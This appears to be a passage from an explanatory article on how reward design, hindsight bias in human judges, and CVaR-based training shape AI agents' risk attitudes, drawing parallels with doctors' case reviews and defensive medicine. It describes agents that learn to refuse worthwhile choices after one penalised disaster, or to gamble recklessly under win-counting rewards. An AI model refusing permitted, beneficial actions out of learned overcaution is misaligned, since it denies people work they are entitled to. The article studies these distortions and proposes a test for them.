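If a gamble has a 1% chance of disaster, 100 independent tries contain no disaster 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If D's loss were 1,000 points instead of 100, the gamble would be worth 1.88 points on average, far less than a sure 10. An agent that averaged its results over 100 tries would turn the gamble down if it had seen even one disaster. In the 37% of cases with no disaster, its average would be 12 and it would keep gambling.

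More tries would help that agent, but not one that counts wins, because it would refuse only if losses became more common than wins.

An averaging agent also needs more tries when the stakes are higher. The larger the loss, the less likely it has to be to make the gamble a bad one. The table shows this for a gamble that otherwise pays 12, compared with a sure 10.

| Size of the rare loss | Chance of loss at which the gamble is worth exactly 10 | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one loss |
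|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8% | About 170 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

In many real tasks, nobody would let an agent incur such a loss enough times to learn from it. The evidence must then come from a simulator, or from someone who can say how likely and how large the loss is.

### One disaster can be enough to make an agent refuse D

One loss in 100 tries shouldn't make an agent avoid D. D beats the sure 10 by 2 points in the other 99 tries, for a total of 198, and falls short by 110 once, so the agent is still 88 points ahead. But if its judges penalise the loss more than 1.8 times as heavily as its size warrants, the total becomes negative and the agent learns to refuse D. Amplified regret far exceeds that threshold because it squares the differences, which gives each point of the loss 55 times the weight of each point of a gain.

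Judges can have the same effect without exaggerating the size of the loss. If they review only runs that ended badly, they won't see most of D's 99 small gains. They may also overestimate in hindsight how likely the loss was. If they put the chance of loss above 1.8%, they will value D at less than 10.

Bad luck can also pull D's average below 10, even if every result is recorded and weighted correctly. This happens when D loses two or more times in 100 tries, which has a 26% chance.

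### How doctors rate the same care after different outcomes

Medicine offers a close human parallel, because doctors often review one another's decisions after something has gone wrong. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge 21 cases of patient harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

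A Dutch experiment added a version with no outcome at all, which shows whether good results raise ratings or bad results lower them. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, sent four cases to 191 emergency physicians and general practitioners, and randomly varied the ending. The cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent to poor care. These are the results for three of them:

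| Case | Intended quality of care | Rated adequate after a good outcome | Rated adequate with no outcome given | Rated adequate after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome nearly halved the share of doctors who approved of good care, while a good outcome made little difference. In the chest pain case, a good outcome had the larger effect, tripling the share who approved of poor care. An agent trained on such ratings could therefore learn to avoid good decisions that turned out badly and repeat poor ones that turned out well.

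The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 15% when no outcome was given and 32% when the outcome was bad. If a judge saw D lose and raised the estimated chance of loss by the same proportion, from 1% to 2.2%, D would seem to be worth about 9.5 points, and taking it would look like a mistake.

But the fourth case is a reason to doubt that this would happen with a very rare loss. It described excellent care for a headache, and the outcome made no reliable difference to the ratings or the estimates, which stayed between 7% and 8%. Plaum and colleagues suggest that doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whichever ending they read. This case had both the rarest bad outcome and the best care, so we can't tell which of the two kept the outcome from affecting the doctors' judgments.

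Outcomes also affect the feedback that doctors in training receive. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, had 62 supervisors score trainees' reasoning in six invented cases where the trainee failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. In one version of each case the patient recovered anyway, and in the other the missed diagnosis caused harm. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after recovery and 5.25 after harm. The usual pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so whether the average score was a pass depended on luck.

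Supervisors also made more negative comments after harm, an average of 2.35 per case compared with 1.80, even though about 97% of their feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the result. So luck can still influence what judges say when they are asked to comment on the process. Since the trainee had made a real mistake in both versions, the lower score may have been fairer. Van Sassen and colleagues did not follow the trainees to see whether the feedback made them more cautious.

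### Does the threat of a lawsuit make doctors too cautious?

Malpractice law imposes large penalties for some bad outcomes. In principle, courts judge the decision, because a patient has to show that the doctor fell below professional standards. But the patient must also have suffered harm, so courts rarely see careless decisions that turned out well. Doctors may respond by practising defensive medicine, either ordering tests of little value or avoiding risky procedures that could help. Ordering extra tests is like buying overpriced insurance, while avoiding a useful procedure is closer to refusing D.

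The US military provides a rare comparison between patients who can sue and patients who cannot. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, who used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty personnel cannot sue when military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue when they are treated at a civilian facility. Their dependants can sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber used dependants and retirees to account for other differences between the two settings. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved some personnel into care where they could sue.

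Both approaches showed that inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, and there was no evidence that patients did worse. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

Weakening liability without removing it had much less effect in emergency departments. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina changed their laws so that emergency patients who sued had to prove gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared scans, hospital admissions and charges for Medicare patients in each state with those in neighbouring states from 1997 to 2011. Only one of the nine comparisons showed a reduction, a 3.6% fall in charges per visit in Georgia.

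The wider evidence is also mixed. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 findings about laws that limit malpractice claims. The findings on diagnostic tests conflicted. For caesareans and other obstetric procedures, ten findings showed reductions, ten showed increases and 30 showed no clear effect. One of the increases came from Frakes and Gruber's later work on the military. But limits on damages for pain and suffering seemed to reduce other kinds of treatment, such as some heart procedures, usually without clear harm to patients. Courtemanche and Garuccio take this as a sign that doctors had been practising defensive medicine.

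Being sued may influence clinicians more than the details of the law do. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesareans, describes a US study in which 17.2% of clinicians who had been sued recommended the operation, compared with 11.3% of those who had not. Other research in the review found only modest effects. The two groups may also have differed before anyone was sued. The review adds that hearing about a colleague's case could be enough to make doctors afraid.

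The military study is good evidence that legal liability makes doctors do more, at least in that setting. It doesn't show that hindsight bias is the reason, because doctors would also respond to a court that judged every decision perfectly. To isolate hindsight, researchers would need to compare how doctors behave under courts that know the outcome with how they behave under courts that don't.

### Choosing caution on purpose

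Designers who fear a rare disaster may want an agent that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One standard way to specify this is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. A number α between 0 and 1 sets what fraction of outcomes to include. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of D's outcomes consist of the 1% chance of losing 100 and another 4% in which it pays 12:

CVaR = (1 × −100 + 4 × 12) / 5 = −10.4

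With α = 1, CVaR includes every outcome and equals the expected value. Lowering α can only reduce a gamble's score or leave it unchanged:

| Gamble | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 (90%) or −40 (10%) | 6.8 | 1.6 | −40 |
| B: 150 (10%) or 8 (90%) | 22.2 | 8 | 8 |
| C: 150 (1%) or 8 (99%) | 9.42 | 8 | 8 |
| D: 12 (99%) or −100 (1%) | 10.88 | 9.76 | 0.8 |

An agent with α = 0.5 would choose the sure 10 over all four gambles. If its designers chose that setting, its caution about B and D would not be a distortion.

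Developers can also teach an attitude to risk through preference labels. Wang and colleagues chose six target attitudes, some cautious and one risk-seeking, and used a formula for each attitude to choose one lottery from each pair. They trained six models on those choices. With DPO, the models made the same choice as the formula on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead did not help.

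The formula judged each lottery by its stated payoffs and odds, so these labels contained no hindsight. DPO can therefore train a model to take account of stakes when the labels reflect them. But the training did not carry over well to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the models' answers differed most on financial risks and much less on health, ethics, recreation and social life.

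### One model with adjustable caution

Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to improve the worst fraction α of its answers. Changing α means training another model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that lets users choose α when they run the model.

The model receives α along with the prompt, and training covers a range of values. For each prompt, the program samples several answers and a small network estimates the score that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. The program then rewards the model according to this formula, where η is that threshold and G is the answer's score, including the usual penalty for drifting from the original model:

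η − max(η − G, 0) / α

An answer above the threshold receives η however good it is, while each point below the threshold subtracts 1/α points, or ten points when α = 0.1. The model also has five sets of adjustments to its parameters, which a separate small network blends according to α. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

Liu and colleagues trained a very small model (70 million parameters) at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. The table shows the average score of the worst 20% and worst 80% of its answers on two of the three tasks. Higher scores mean safer answers or more positive film reviews.

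| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, trained separately for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Earlier method, fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Earlier method, fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Original model, given α in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

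The adjustable model did almost as well as separate models trained for each level. On safety, however, adjusting it helped little, because the model fixed at α = 0.1 did nearly as well at both levels. Adjustment was more useful for film reviews, where that cautious model did worse on the broader measure. The review scores varied a lot between training runs, so small differences in them mean little.

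Most of these scores came from the same kind of automatic scorer that guided the training. As a further check, Liu and colleagues had another language model compare the answers. It chose the separately trained models' answers over the adjustable model's in 49% to 56% of comparisons, depending on the task and level. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

The method does not specify which α to use. A user could also raise α to make a model less careful, so Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in fields such as medicine allow only a tested range of values and record which ones are chosen.

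### Extra caution doesn't repair the signal

The risk in these experiments is that the model will write a bad answer. If chance affects the outcome after the model has answered, CVaR reflects this only through the reward. Suppose developers have fitted a reward of 11.3 to choosing gamble A, as happened with judges who compared results, and the reward for the sure 10 is 10. The agent's worst answers would then seem to be the ones that took the sure 10, and lowering α would push the agent further towards A.

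Calculating CVaR over the results would help in some cases. If each win gets a reward of 1, each loss −1 and the sure 10 gets 0, an agent with α = 0.1 would correctly refuse A and C and accept D. But it would still refuse B, because B usually loses and CVaR cannot raise its score. It would also accept D if the rare loss were 1,000 points, because the reward for a loss would still be −1. Setting α below 0.02 would make it refuse that version, but also the original D.

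CVaR therefore adds caution to whatever signal the developers supply. This may offset a tendency to gamble on some choices, but it can't restore information the signal has lost about the stakes. With rewards in points, α = 1 already ranks all four gambles correctly, and a lower α adds caution that the developers may or may not want.

### How to test for the distortion

The experiment that nobody seems to have run, with three copies of one model rewarded for points, for wins or for signed squared differences, could detect the distortion. A few details would make its results easier to interpret:

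1. All three copies meet the same random events in training, so none is luckier than the others.
2. Each copy tries every gamble about 10,000 times, so it sees roughly 100 examples of a 1% event.
3. The copies then face gambles with new payoffs and in new settings, with the odds stated. They also face familiar gambles from training without the odds.
4. Some questions announce that the copy will see the result of its own choice, some that it will see both results, and the rest mention no feedback.

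The researchers would have to scale the three rewards so that the updates are similar in size. They would also have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, because it could make training favor the number of wins even for the copy rewarded in points. Repeating each kind of training run several times would show how much the copies differ by chance, and testing the original model would show which habits existed before training.

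The new settings could be ordinary work in which the agent is told to save as much time as possible on average. For example, skipping a check might save 2 minutes but carry a 1% chance of causing 110 minutes of repairs. This has the same structure as D, and skipping is the right choice. If there were instead a 10% chance of 50 minutes of repairs, the choice would resemble A and the agent should do the check. For B, the agent could spend 2 minutes looking for a shortcut that has a 10% chance of saving 142 minutes.

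The four gambles alone would not reveal an important fault, because an agent that had never seen a 1% event would still correctly refuse C and accept D. Adding two gambles with higher stakes would expose the fault. Gamble E has a 99% chance of paying 12 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth 1.88 on average. Gamble F has a 99% chance of paying 8 and a 1% chance of paying 1,500, so it is worth 22.92. The table shows which gambles an agent would choose over a sure 10 in familiar tasks without stated odds.

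| Cause | A | B | C | D | E | F | If the odds are stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | Sure 10 | Gamble | Sure 10 | Gamble | Sure 10 | Gamble | No change |
| Win-counting | Gamble | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 10 | No change |
| Amplified regret | Sure 10 | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Gamble | No change |
| Success means at least 12 points | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | No change |
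| Winning runs taken at face value | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Correct choices |
| Rare outcomes missing from training | Sure 10 | Gamble | Sure 10 | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 10 | Correct choices |
| CVaR with α = 0.1 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | No change |

The last column, which separates false beliefs from changed aims, assumes that the agent believes the stated odds and uses them.

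The announcements would test whether the agent had learned from human writing how people react to promised feedback. If it had, it might change its first choice as soon as it read an announcement. A preference learned from the reward should appear with or without one, provided no training prompt mentioned feedback. If the agent followed the pattern in the human experiments, a promise to show both results would mainly make it keener on gambles that usually win, such as A, D and E. A promise to show only its own result would make it keener on long shots too. The original model should then react in the same way, because it learned from the same writing.

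A smaller version of the experiment could isolate the effect of rare events. If researchers trained many copies on points but let each try E only 100 times, about 37% would never encounter the loss. When nobody states the odds, those copies should accept E and the others should refuse it.
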